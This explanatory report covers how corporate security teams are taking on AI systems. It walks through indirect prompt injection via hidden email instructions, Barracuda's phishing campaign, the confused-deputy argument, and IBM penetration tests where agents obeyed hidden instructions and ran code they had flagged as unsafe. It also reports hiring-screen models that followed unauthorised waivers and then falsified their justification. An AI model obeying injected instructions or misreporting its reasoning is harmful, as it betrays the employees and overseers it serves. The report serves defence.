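# How corporate security teams are taking on AI systems and adversarial prompts, and why the work is unfamiliar to them

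## What security teams do and how AI systems entered their remit

A corporate security team, usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects an organisation's networks, software and data from people who want to steal, alter or block them. Its remit, meaning the systems and risks it is formally responsible for, changed slowly for years. It covered office networks, laptops, servers, cloud accounts, the company's own applications, and the suppliers with access to any of these. Since about 2023 companies have been adding AI systems to it, above all products that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the resulting work is familiar, but most security staff are new to other parts, especially defending a model against text written to make it misbehave. They disagree about how new this work is and whether they should be responsible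 for it.

### How a team divides its work

Large companies split security among several groups, though the divisions vary, and in a small firm two or three people may cover everything. Application security engineers work with software developers to review designs and code, run scanning tools and advise on fixes. The security operations centre (SOC) watches logs and alerts, often around the clock, and responds to incidents, for example by cutting an infected laptop off from the network. Penetration testers attack the company's own systems with permission and report how they got in. Testing that imitates a real attacker's goals and methods is called red teaming.

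Identity and access staff control which people and programs can log in to what. They follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Risk and compliance staff check the company against laws, contracts and standards, and keep the list of known risks, including residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all chosen controls are in place. Normally an executive on the business side accepts residual risk, and the security team only describes it.

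Outside firms do a good deal of this work. The *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) from ISG, a technology research and advisory firm, surveyed 201 senior decision-makers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 41% reported a balanced mix of internal staff and managed security service providers, contractors that run security operations for clients.

### An ordinary flaw, from discovery to retest

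Suppose a penetration tester logs in to an online shop as a customer, types a stray quotation mark into the order search box and gets a database error. The error suggests that the application pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. After a few more tries, the tester enters text that the database runs as a command, and can now read and change every other customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases, and security staff have known about it since the late 1990s.

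The tester records the exact input, account and response so that a colleague can reproduce the result. After doing this, an application security engineer scores the flaw, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard that runs from 0 to 10. The score comes from fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, whether the attack needs unusual conditions, an account or a second person's mistake, and how much secrecy, accuracy and availability the company would lose. Here the attack works over the network, needs only an ordinary account, and does serious damage to secrecy and accuracy but none to availability. Version 3.1 of the standard converts these answers to an impact part of about 5.2 and an exploitability part of about 2.8. Their sum is slightly more than 8.0, which the standard rounds up to 8.1. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high",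 and company policy sets a deadline for each band, often some weeks for a flaw of this grade.

A developer then rewrites the search function with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the text cannot be run as part of the command. A colleague reviews the change, automated tests run, and the company releases the patch. If the patch has to wait, an executive signs to accept the remaining risk. The SOC also searches old logs for the same pattern, in case somebody found the flaw earlier. After the release, the tester repeats the original input and some variants, confirms that none of them work, and closes the ticket.

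The whole routine depends on a few usually unstated conditions: the same input gives the same result each time, someone can identify the faulty lines of code, and a clean retest confirms the fix. These conditions hold less reliably for language models, which take in instructions and data as a single stream of text.

### AI systems, agents and adversarial prompts

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. A company that rents its model from a supplier still has its own system to secure, because it decides which documents the model can search and which records it can change. According to a summary by Farmer and Abutouq of the law firm Wilson Elser, draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) apply the term more broadly, to anything that uses AI capabilities, including applications, infrastructure and organisations.

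An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing records, through tools it can call. The US government's definition is close to this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards institute wrote with two federal security agencies, describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools, so that it can act autonomously towards a specified goal. (The agencies write "SI agent", because "super intelligence" is now the US government's name for AI.)

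An adversarial prompt is input written to make a model do something its operator or user does not want. Prompt injection is an adversarial prompt that overrides the task a developer or user set, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads. For example, a stranger might email a company whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail, and include a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the employee using it may never find out. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user enters to get a model to break its own rules of conduct, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction.

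Prompt injection and jailbreaks belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, which also covers poisoned training data, stolen models and misleading inputs. The field's vocabulary is still changing, and on 9 November NIST (2026) released a new draft of its terminology, this time focused on attacks on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without approval. It puts company data into systems that the security team cannot see, even though it is not an attack. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, risk and security, 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation use AI, while 38% reported a formal, comprehensive policy on it. These figures give a rough sense of the conditions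 for shadow AI but do not measure it directly, since using a tool where no policy exists is different from using one that the company forbids. In polling of security executives for *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), from IANS, which sells research and advice to CISOs, 56% said they block most AI tools and permit a defined list, and about a quarter said they allow most tools and block particular ones. IANS assumes that employees will find ways to use AI whatever the policy.

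### Three jobs that surveys mix

"AI security" can refer to three different jobs. NIST separated them in December 2025 in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. One job is using AI for defence, as when a security operations centre has a model sort its alerts. Another is resisting attackers who use AI to write more convincing fraudulent email and find software flaws faster. The third is securing the organisation's own AI systems, so that nobody can, for example, talk a customer-service agent into refunding a stranger. This report is about the third job and covers the other two only where they compete with it for staff and money.

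The three jobs compete with one another. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the profile, expects every organisation to have to deal with all three, and in most companies the same CISO will be responsible for them. The jobs also overlap, because a model that sorts alerts for the SOC is itself an AI system, and an attacker who can write text into the logs it reads can try to instruct it.

Many published figures cover only one of the jobs, and readers easily mistake it for another. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that the share of IT and security professionals actively using AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to the training company SANS Institute. *Cybersecurity leaders investing in AI and agentic defenses* (2026), a study of 500 senior corporate security leaders by EY, which sells security consulting, covers attacks that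 use AI and budgets for AI tools to defend against them. A company could score high on both measures and still have a customer chatbot that nobody has tested. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a more relevant comparison by PwC, another consultancy, in which security leaders felt least prepared for threats against AI systems.

### How far the remit has widened

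The longest run of comparable figures comes from ISACA's annual State of Cybersecurity survey. ISACA added questions about AI to the 2024 edition, which Adobe sponsored and more than 1,800 cybersecurity professionals answered. In ISACA's *Nearly Half of Companies Exclude Cybersecurity Teams*, 35% of respondents said that they or their team had helped develop policy on AI use, and 45% reported no part in developing, onboarding or implementing AI. The title overstates the result, because the 45% are respondents, not companies. A year later, ISACA found that 47% had helped develop AI governance and 40% had helped implement AI, up from 29%. In the 2026 edition, published on 22 September, 56% of respondents worldwide had helped write a policy on AI use, and 51% now help develop, onboard or implement AI systems (Hinton, *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, 2026).

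| Edition | Respondents | Helped with AI policy or governance | Helped develop, onboard or implement AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | more than 1,800 | 35% | 29% |
| 2025 | more than 3,800 | 47% | 40% |
| 2026 | more than 1,800 | 56% | 51% |

Samples of this size make chance an unlikely explanation for jumps of nine to twelve points. The European answers moved the same way. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) put 740 European respondents at 51% for governance and 46% for implementation, and in 2026 a smaller European group of 494 reached 60% and 54%. (Those European figures also circulate as if they were the worldwide ones, for instance in the account by Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*.)

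The meaning of these answers is less certain. Someone who commented once on a draft policy could say they had "helped". The people who answer may also change from year to year, and ISACA, which sells a credential in AI security management, has an interest in the trend. The implementation question covers AI of any kind, so a team that installed an AI threat detector for its own SOC could truthfully say yes. Such tools spread over the same period: 28% of respondents used AI to automate threat detection and response in 2024 and 32% in 2025, and among teams that use AI the share was 41% in 2026. Some of the rise from 29% to 51% therefore probably reflects AI for defence. The policy figure is less affected by this problem, and it rose by almost as much, from 35% to 56%. On balance, security staff do seem to have become more involved with AI, but the series gives little indication of how much authority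 they have over it.

In ISG's study of 201 decision-makers, respondents most commonly described the security team as a co-owner in delivering AI. ISG defines this as a joint governance role with the data, IT or engineering department, including decision rights over which uses of AI go ahead. Other teams act as advisers, who give guidance but decide nothing, or as policy gatekeepers, who write and enforce the rules for AI use. If an agent leaks customer records, a co-owner shares responsibility for having approved it, whereas an adviser can point to any warning the company ignored. The median respondent's firm has 10,000 employees, and 64% of respondents were C-level executives, including some chief executives and technology chiefs. Executives may describe ownership as shared even where their analysts' involvement is limited to a monthly meeting. Of the same respondents, 58% said their current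 network and security controls account for AI partially, with known gaps, and 27% said their architecture and policies do not explicitly account for it at all.

IANS notes that bias, regulatory questions and transparency fall outside the usual scope of cybersecurity, and that CISOs are unsure which of these their own department should handle. Half of the organisations in its polling have set up a dedicated AI governance committee, which also includes legal, compliance and business staff. IANS nonetheless concludes that AI "belongs to the CISO", because security leaders combine technical depth with experience of managing risk. CISOs are IANS's customers, so this conclusion may be biased in their favour.

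Companies have also raised their security budgets, though it is uncertain by how much. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) draws on a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders, which the consultancy ran with GLG, a firm that connects clients with industry experts. Respondents' cybersecurity spending grew by 12% in 2025, compared with the 7% they had earlier expected, and more than 80% are continuing to raise budgets into 2027. BCG argues that security teams' responsibilities are growing even faster. It says CISOs, who already protect networks, devices, cloud environments, applications, data, identities and suppliers, are now also responsible for models, agents, prompts, training data, synthetic data, AI-generated code and "non-human identities", meaning the accounts under which programs log in. Fewer than a fifth of respondents had any tool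 to detect prompt injection.

Other surveys found slower growth. ISG's respondents reported an average rise of 5% for 2026, and 58% of them called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes largely flat budgets in which AI is the leading driver of new spending. Different samples may explain much of the difference. BCG also writes for vendors and investors as well as CISOs, and its 12% figure covers all three jobs together, so it does not show a 12% rise in spending on protecting a company's own models. If budgets are closer to flat, the money for AI systems has to come from other parts of the security budget.

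Security teams are shorter of staff than of money. In ISACA's 2026 results, as Hinton reports them, 58% of respondents called their team understaffed and 49% had open positions. The fastest-growing skill gap was "LLM SecOps", which roughly means running language models securely. 45% named it as lacking among security professionals, 21 points more than in 2024. To make up for missing technical skills, 35% of teams rely more on AI or automation, which gives them more AI systems to secure. 64% had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident, and 8% ran them regularly. These exercises combine two jobs, since their scenarios include both data leaks through a company's AI systems and fraud by outsiders who use AI.

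Practitioners disagree about who should do the work. Some regard an AI system as one more kind of software and want existing security teams to extend their current methods to it. Others think adversarial prompts differ so much from ordinary flaws that companies need specialists with a background in machine learning and AI red teaming. Still others would leave most of the work to the developers who build AI systems, the suppliers who sell the models and the business owners who decide to deploy them, while the security team sets rules and gives advice.

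## Why an adversarial prompt does not behave like an ordinary attack

The disagreement over who should protect AI systems is partly a technical one, about how closely an adversarial prompt resembles the flaws that security teams already know how to find and fix. An email assistant illustrates both the similarities and the differences.

Suppose an assistant that summarises incoming mail can also search an employee's mailbox and send mail from the employee's account. Every morning the employee asks it to summarise the new messages. One day these include an email from a stranger that looks like a routine delivery notice. It also contains an instruction, which the mail program does not display, for the assistant to send recent invoices to an outside address.

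To produce the summary, the assistant's software assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may call, the employee's request and the full contents of the new messages, including the hidden passage. The model then continues the text. The software displays the continuation if it is a summary, and sends mail if it includes a correctly formatted request to use the send-mail tool. The mail server has then received a valid request from a valid account, though no program has crashed and nobody has stolen a password. The employee may see only an ordinary summary.

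Attackers already send messages of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda, an email security company, analysed in October. The emails combined a lure for the human reader, such as a password-protected attachment, with hidden instructions that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Senders hid such instructions in invisible text, zero-width characters, encoded data and comments in the email's code. In another case, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its account is evidence that attackers use the method, but not of how often it works. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that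 criminals are developing tools for the method.

### Commands and data

The hidden passage works much like the text the penetration tester typed into the online shop's search box. In both cases, a developer joined trusted commands and a stranger's text into one string, and a machine acted on all of it.

The shop's developer removed the flaw with a parameterised query. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an application security non-profit, recommends the same method. The developer first writes the complete command, "find the account balance of the user named ?", with the question mark as a placeholder for the customer's value. This fixes the command's structure, including which table the database reads and which condition it applies. When the customer's value arrives, the database only compares it with the names in the table. If an attacker enters a name followed by an extra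 condition that is always true, the database looks for a user whose name is that entire string and finds nobody.

A language model processes commands and data together, with no earlier step that fixes the command. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses all the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It then adds one token and repeats the calculation. Developers add markers to label text as system instructions, a user's request or the output of a tool, and they train models to give some labels priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites studies in which moving instructions from one labelled role to another often left the output unchanged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering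 practice, but not a hard security boundary.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this confusion of data with commands back to the buffer overflows of the 1990s, in which an attacker's data spilled into the parts of memory that control a program. Engineers responded by checking the length of inputs and by using memory that can hold data but cannot run it. In databases, they used parameterised queries to separate data from commands. The paper lists the fix for prompt injection as open, explaining that natural language has no grammar to enforce this separation and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

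Even complete separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can still mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example through the values it passes to a tool. If the stranger's email contains a false bank account number and the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the assistant can treat the email purely as data and still pay the wrong person.

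### The confused deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the best-known argument against the SQL comparison in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because people who know web security will expect a remedy as complete as the parameterised query. It proposes the confused deputy as a precedent instead.

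The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. According to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the user did not, so it overwrote the billing records.

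According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the company and the user but had no way to specify which to use for a particular request. His remedy was the "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to supply.

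The email assistant likewise holds the employee's authority over the mailbox while it processes text from a stranger who has none. But Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The assistant's request to send mail results from one calculation over the whole text, and no line of code records whether the employee's sentence or the stranger's led to it. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

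In some places he writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and in others that the risk cannot be mitigated. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because researchers are still working on models that would keep the two kinds of text apart and nobody has shown that this is impossible. He also writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, but *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the FBI, criticized software makers for continuing to ship products with the flaw. Those makers had an effective remedy they did not apply, but the company with the email assistant has no equivalent.

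*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* endorses the comparison between prompt injection and ordinary attacks that David C warns about. Both still recommend limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. They differ mainly over what a web developer is likely to conclude from the comparison.

### The same words from different people

A hidden passage in a stranger's email might match, word for word, a request that an employee makes every month, such as "Send the recent invoices to our accountant at this address." A filter that examines only the wording can't tell the two apart, because the difference is in who wrote them.

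*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this with a system that uses a language model to screen job applicants. Only an administrator may waive a mandatory qualification in this system, so the same instruction to drop the requirement and shortlist a candidate is a valid exception from an administrator and an attack from an ordinary evaluator. The researchers gave four models 56 CVs and sent the instruction from a user without permission to waive the requirement. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. This fell to 6% when the prompt also stated who could authorise changes, and to about 1% when the researchers marked the user's text with special characters between the words as well. One of the four models continued to follow instructions hidden inside the CVs even after similar marking.

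Refusing every such request would have stopped the attacks but also blocked the administrators. With both protections in place, three of the four models carried out all the authorised requests. They could do this because the application supplied the user's identity separately, which also meant that merely claiming to be an administrator seldom worked. The requests followed fixed scripts, and an attacker who adapted might do better. Roy and colleagues conclude that the application itself must enforce permissions for consequential actions.

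The sender's identity helps less with email, because strangers write to companies to ask for things such as copies of invoices. An assistant that ignored every outside request would be of little use for correspondence. The company has to decide which requests the assistant may act on, and from whom, and much of that is a business decision.

### Threat models, scans and tests

The routine that dealt with the online shop's flaw began with a threat model, drawn up before the penetration tester logged in, which listed what attackers could reach and what they could do from there. The reachable parts of the shop were mostly forms and login pages, whereas those of the assistant include everything it reads. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), a study of a common protocol for connecting models to tools, treats any data that enters the model's context as a potential control signal, including tools'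 descriptions of themselves. Barracuda's examples included hidden text in a CV and in web documentation that a coding assistant might consult. To assess the possible damage, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. On that assumption, anyone who knows the employee's email address could potentially access the mailbox.

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, observe that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. Scanning tools depend on both assumptions. A scanner can search the shop's code for places where the application pastes a customer's text into a database command, and a developer can correct each one it finds. The assistant works by joining outside text to instructions, so the same search would flag every assistant. A scanner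 can still find ordinary bugs in the surrounding software and list the assistant's tools and permissions, but it cannot identify a line of code that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions.

Testers also need to report how often an adversarial prompt works, whereas for the shop's flaw they only had to report whether it worked. Suppose a tester sends the assistant a message with a hidden instruction and gets back a normal summary. The same message may work on the next attempt, because most products choose partly at random among the likely next tokens, and because the other emails in the mailbox change the text the model receives. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend randomised tests under varied conditions for this reason. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rates each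 finding from 1 to 10 for how consistently testers can reproduce it across repeated trials and reworded prompts.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If a single hostile email succeeds with probability p, then n independent emails all fail with probability (1−p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^n. With p at 2% and 100 emails, the attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

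| Chance that one try succeeds | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | more than 99.9% |

The same formula limits what a clean test can prove. Suppose a team sends 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would occur about 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A rate just under 1% would still give an attacker roughly a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 emails. To claim with the same confidence that the chance of any succeeding in 100 is less than 5%, the team would need to send about 5,800 emails without a success.

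All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, meaning that p is the same each time and the result of one try has no effect on the next. Real attempts can violate this assumption. If an assistant always gives the same answer to the same text, sending one failed email 100 times gains the attacker nothing, and the formula overstates the danger. The formula understates the danger when an attacker learns from each failure. Suppose, for example, that p starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after every failed try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 49%, compared with 18% for an attacker who learns nothing. In twenty tries it is 92%, compared with 33%.

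The test emails are also not a random sample of what attackers will send, since testers mostly use attacks they already know. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* distinguishes two ways a model can resist a hidden instruction. The model may recognize that the text came from a web page or an email and carries no authority, or it may match the text to a well-known attack in its training data. Matching alone can produce a good test score, but it gives no protection against unfamiliar wording. The paper cites work in which human red-teamers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The 1% bound from 300 clean tests therefore applies only to emails like those in the test, sent by an attacker who does not adapt.

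A company has one advantage, because failed attempts can leave traces. David C expects attackers to need several rounds to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant may be able to practise on a private account, where the target's SOC has no logs.

### Detecting, scoring and repairing

Crude SQL injection attempts tend to leave odd punctuation in web logs and a trail of database errors. The email attack can consist of ordinary prose followed by an ordinary sent message. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker gets in through a minor tool and has the agent change contracts and approve payments.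 Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company discovers the fraud late.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events. An analyst who gets an alert that the stranger's email contains hidden instructions still does not know whether the assistant sent the invoices. To find out, the SOC needs a record of which tools the assistant called and what content it passed to them, and many existing logs may not include this.

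A model's explanation is poor evidence that its decision is sound. In the hiring tests, Roy and colleagues found new problems in the model's justification in all 93 cases where an attack reversed its decision. In one example, the model changed a qualification it had recorded as missing to "met" and gave a reason to support this. A manager who read only the record might think the decision was sound.

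Adversarial prompts are hard to score because the Common Vulnerability Scoring System has no field for a success rate. Suppose the company sets the assistant to read incoming mail automatically, and the hidden instruction works 2% of the time. The attack comes over the network, needs no account and no action by another person, and seriously damages confidentiality and integrity. If the scorer decides that the attack needs no unusual conditions, version 3.1 gives it 9.1, or "critical". If the scorer treats the model's rare compliance as an unusual condition, the score is 7.4, or "high". Company policy may set quite different deadlines for fixing critical and high vulnerabilities.

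*LLM in the Middle* (2025) found a similar spread when it scored the same threats with this standard and with OWASP's risk rating. OWASP's method usually gave higher ratings and labelled six threats critical, while the standard labelled none. Many different jailbreaks also received the same severity, which gives teams little help in deciding what to fix first. OWASP has since published version 0.8 of a scoring system for AI agents, which builds on the newer version 4.0 of the standard and adds ten factors that can amplify a risk. These include autonomy, memory and non-determinism, according to *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, a blog post by the AI security vendor Lakera.

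After scoring, the online shop's developer rewrote one function. The assistant's developer can reword the standing instructions, add a guardrail or remove some of the assistant's permissions, but usually cannot retrain a model that belongs to a supplier. The developer can easily block the exact wording of the stranger's email, but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability, much as public catalogues list types of software flaw apart from individual cases. The team can then close the ticket for one email while the entry for prompt injection stays open. The shop's executive accepted the risk for some weeks until the patch was ready, but an executive accepts the risk of prompt injection for as long as the company runs the assistant.

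A retest also proves less and goes out of date sooner. If an attack worked 2% of the time, a few failed repeats of the original email are almost no evidence that the flaw is fixed, so the team has to run hundreds of attempts with varied wording. It should also confirm that the assistant still carries out the employee's legitimate requests. Roy and colleagues point out that a change to the model, the prompts or the permissions can alter the behaviour on which an earlier approval was based. If a company rents its model, the supplier may change it on its own schedule.

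### Flaws that security already lives with

Security teams have long worked around flaws that nobody can remove, so adversarial prompts are probably less foreign to them than they look. Sinha and colleagues give two examples. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that lets one program infer another's secrets, and engineers consider it unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, is inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI systems.

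Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person, is an even closer parallel. A software patch can't stop employees from being tricked, so companies filter incoming mail, limit what any one person can do and require a second approval for large payments. Barracuda's advice for AI assistants is partly the same, since it recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details.

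These precedents weaken the claim that a flaw without a patch is new to security staff. The remaining differences are mostly in how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how well a defender can check for abuse. An attacker normally has to get code running on the victim's processor to exploit Spectre, and needs control of a network that announces routes to abuse BGP, but can attack the assistant with one email. Network operators can also check many route announcements against signed records of who holds which addresses, while defenders have no such record for checking whether a sentence in an email is a legitimate instruction.

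An AI assistant has less to check a message against than an employee does. An employee who receives a strange payment request can remember last month's conversation with the supplier, or call them. People also differ, so an email that fools one may not fool the next, and anyone who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. Assistants that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a message that works on one may work on thousands. An assistant also reads messages that a busy employee would delete unopened.

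In other respects it is easier to control than a person. A company can stop it from writing to outside addresses, record everything it does or switch it off, none of which is practical with sales staff. Sinha and colleagues add that AI systems, unlike internet routing, are not yet locked into insecure designs, so companies still have time to choose safer ones. David C is more worried about how they will use that time. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that suffered breaches over the next decade.

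## The view that securing AI extends existing security work

Some practitioners accept that nobody can patch adversarial prompts away and still see securing AI systems as part of their ordinary job. They point out that a model is one component of a product that is otherwise conventional software. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, make the fullest case for this view. They describe AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the red teaming that security staff already do, and want companies to add AI expertise to existing teams. Their paper is about testing, but much of its reasoning would also apply to design reviews and incident response.

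### The whole system as the target

An attacker who wants invoices from the company with the email assistant could hide an instruction in a message, steal an employee's password, exploit a bug in the assistant's login page, or break into the firm that hosts its search index. Only the first of these routes goes through the model, so a tester would need to examine both the model and the systems around it to find them all. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers look for the weakest point, whether or not it counts as AI, so a test limited to the model or to the surrounding systems fails to imitate them.

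They add that individually safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. The second point matters more for adversarial prompts because, if it is correct, security staff can do useful work on the assistant without first making its model trustworthy.

The existing profession also has procedures that AI red teams mostly lack. Before a test, a red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the forbidden actions and the testers' legal protection. Afterwards they follow coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination in AI. Researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which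 patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Security staff have adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Sinha and colleagues expect them to do the same with AI, and think extending existing institutions will be faster and cheaper than building new ones. That history is encouraging, but none of those earlier changes introduced software that might follow instructions in any text it processes.

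### What each kind of red team writes about

Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional, or "cyber", red teaming to show how far apart the two groups are. They sorted the papers by which stages of a test each one mentioned. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms in advance, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. All 99 described exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

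The finding that all 99 AI red-teaming papers attacked an AI component is not very informative, since such papers do so almost by definition. The finding that none of the cyber papers did is more interesting, but some of them may concern systems with no AI, and companies keep most of their test reports confidential. The comparison also reuses a review by largely the same researchers. It is good evidence that the two research communities write about different things, but weaker evidence about what working testers do. It also doesn't clearly favour existing security teams, which have better procedures but, on this evidence, had no published record of attacking AI components.

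Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that AI red teams concentrate on the flaws of individual models and neglect how a model behaves inside an application, with real users and other software. They propose keeping model-level testing and adding system-level questioning at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the design stage it would ask how data could leak or be corrupted between components.

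Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from security's decades of experience with testing and reporting, which supports the Carnegie Mellon position. But they also think cybersecurity narrowed red teaming to finding ways to break things. Their ideal team would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the company uses the system. A security department that took over AI testing with its usual staff would meet only part of their proposal.

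### Penetration tests of two agent products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that IBM Research staff ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. They wanted to know whether commercial products have the same weaknesses as open-source agents, even though they go through stricter reviews.

The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing software. A user reports a bug, and a developer tags the report for the assistant. One or more agents then read the report and a copy of the code to suggest a repair, and a second group can draft the changes. The testers considered attacks by an outsider, who can only view the code and file reports, and by an owner, who can also change the code. They asked whether each could read or corrupt other people's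 code, or take over the servers that run the assistant. They had the product's source code and an isolated copy to attack, though they think a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information.

An outsider could do both kinds of damage. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false error message could lead it to propose a harmful repair. GitHub's formatting also let the testers hide instructions that the assistant read but the developer did not see. The testers took over the servers by using the assistant's ability to run system commands. Its developers had allowed only a short list of apparently harmless commands, but some had little-known features that could start any other program. From the servers, the testers reached cloud storage holding copies of other customers' code, because nobody had properly isolated the assistant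 from the company's internal resources.

The second product lets users build and publish their own agents. The testers treated an ordinary user as the attacker and checked whether that user could reach restricted parts of the hosting platform. The platform ran users' code with few restrictions. In one test the model identified code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Another feature ran code without involving the model, so safety training could not have helped. The testers found security certificates, details of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions.

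A penetration tester who had never worked on AI would recognize most of these failures: excessive permissions, weak isolation, unrestricted network access and an overly broad list of allowed commands. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to long-known classes. A later survey by the security vendor Adversa AI, reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), supports this. It found that attackers could get past the command filters of ten of 11 popular open-source agents, because the filters checked the text of a command but the system's command interpreter could then change that text. The other agent, Continue, blocked every attempt.

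Two products are a small sample, and testers with a conventional background may find mostly conventional flaws. The interviews that followed the IBM tests also complicate the argument, because existing alarms missed the attack even though existing security staff would have recognised the flaws. The first product's developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was safe because it had long hosted other applications. Its monitoring was designed to detect anomalous behaviour, but it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

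### Code Red and the halt to Windows development

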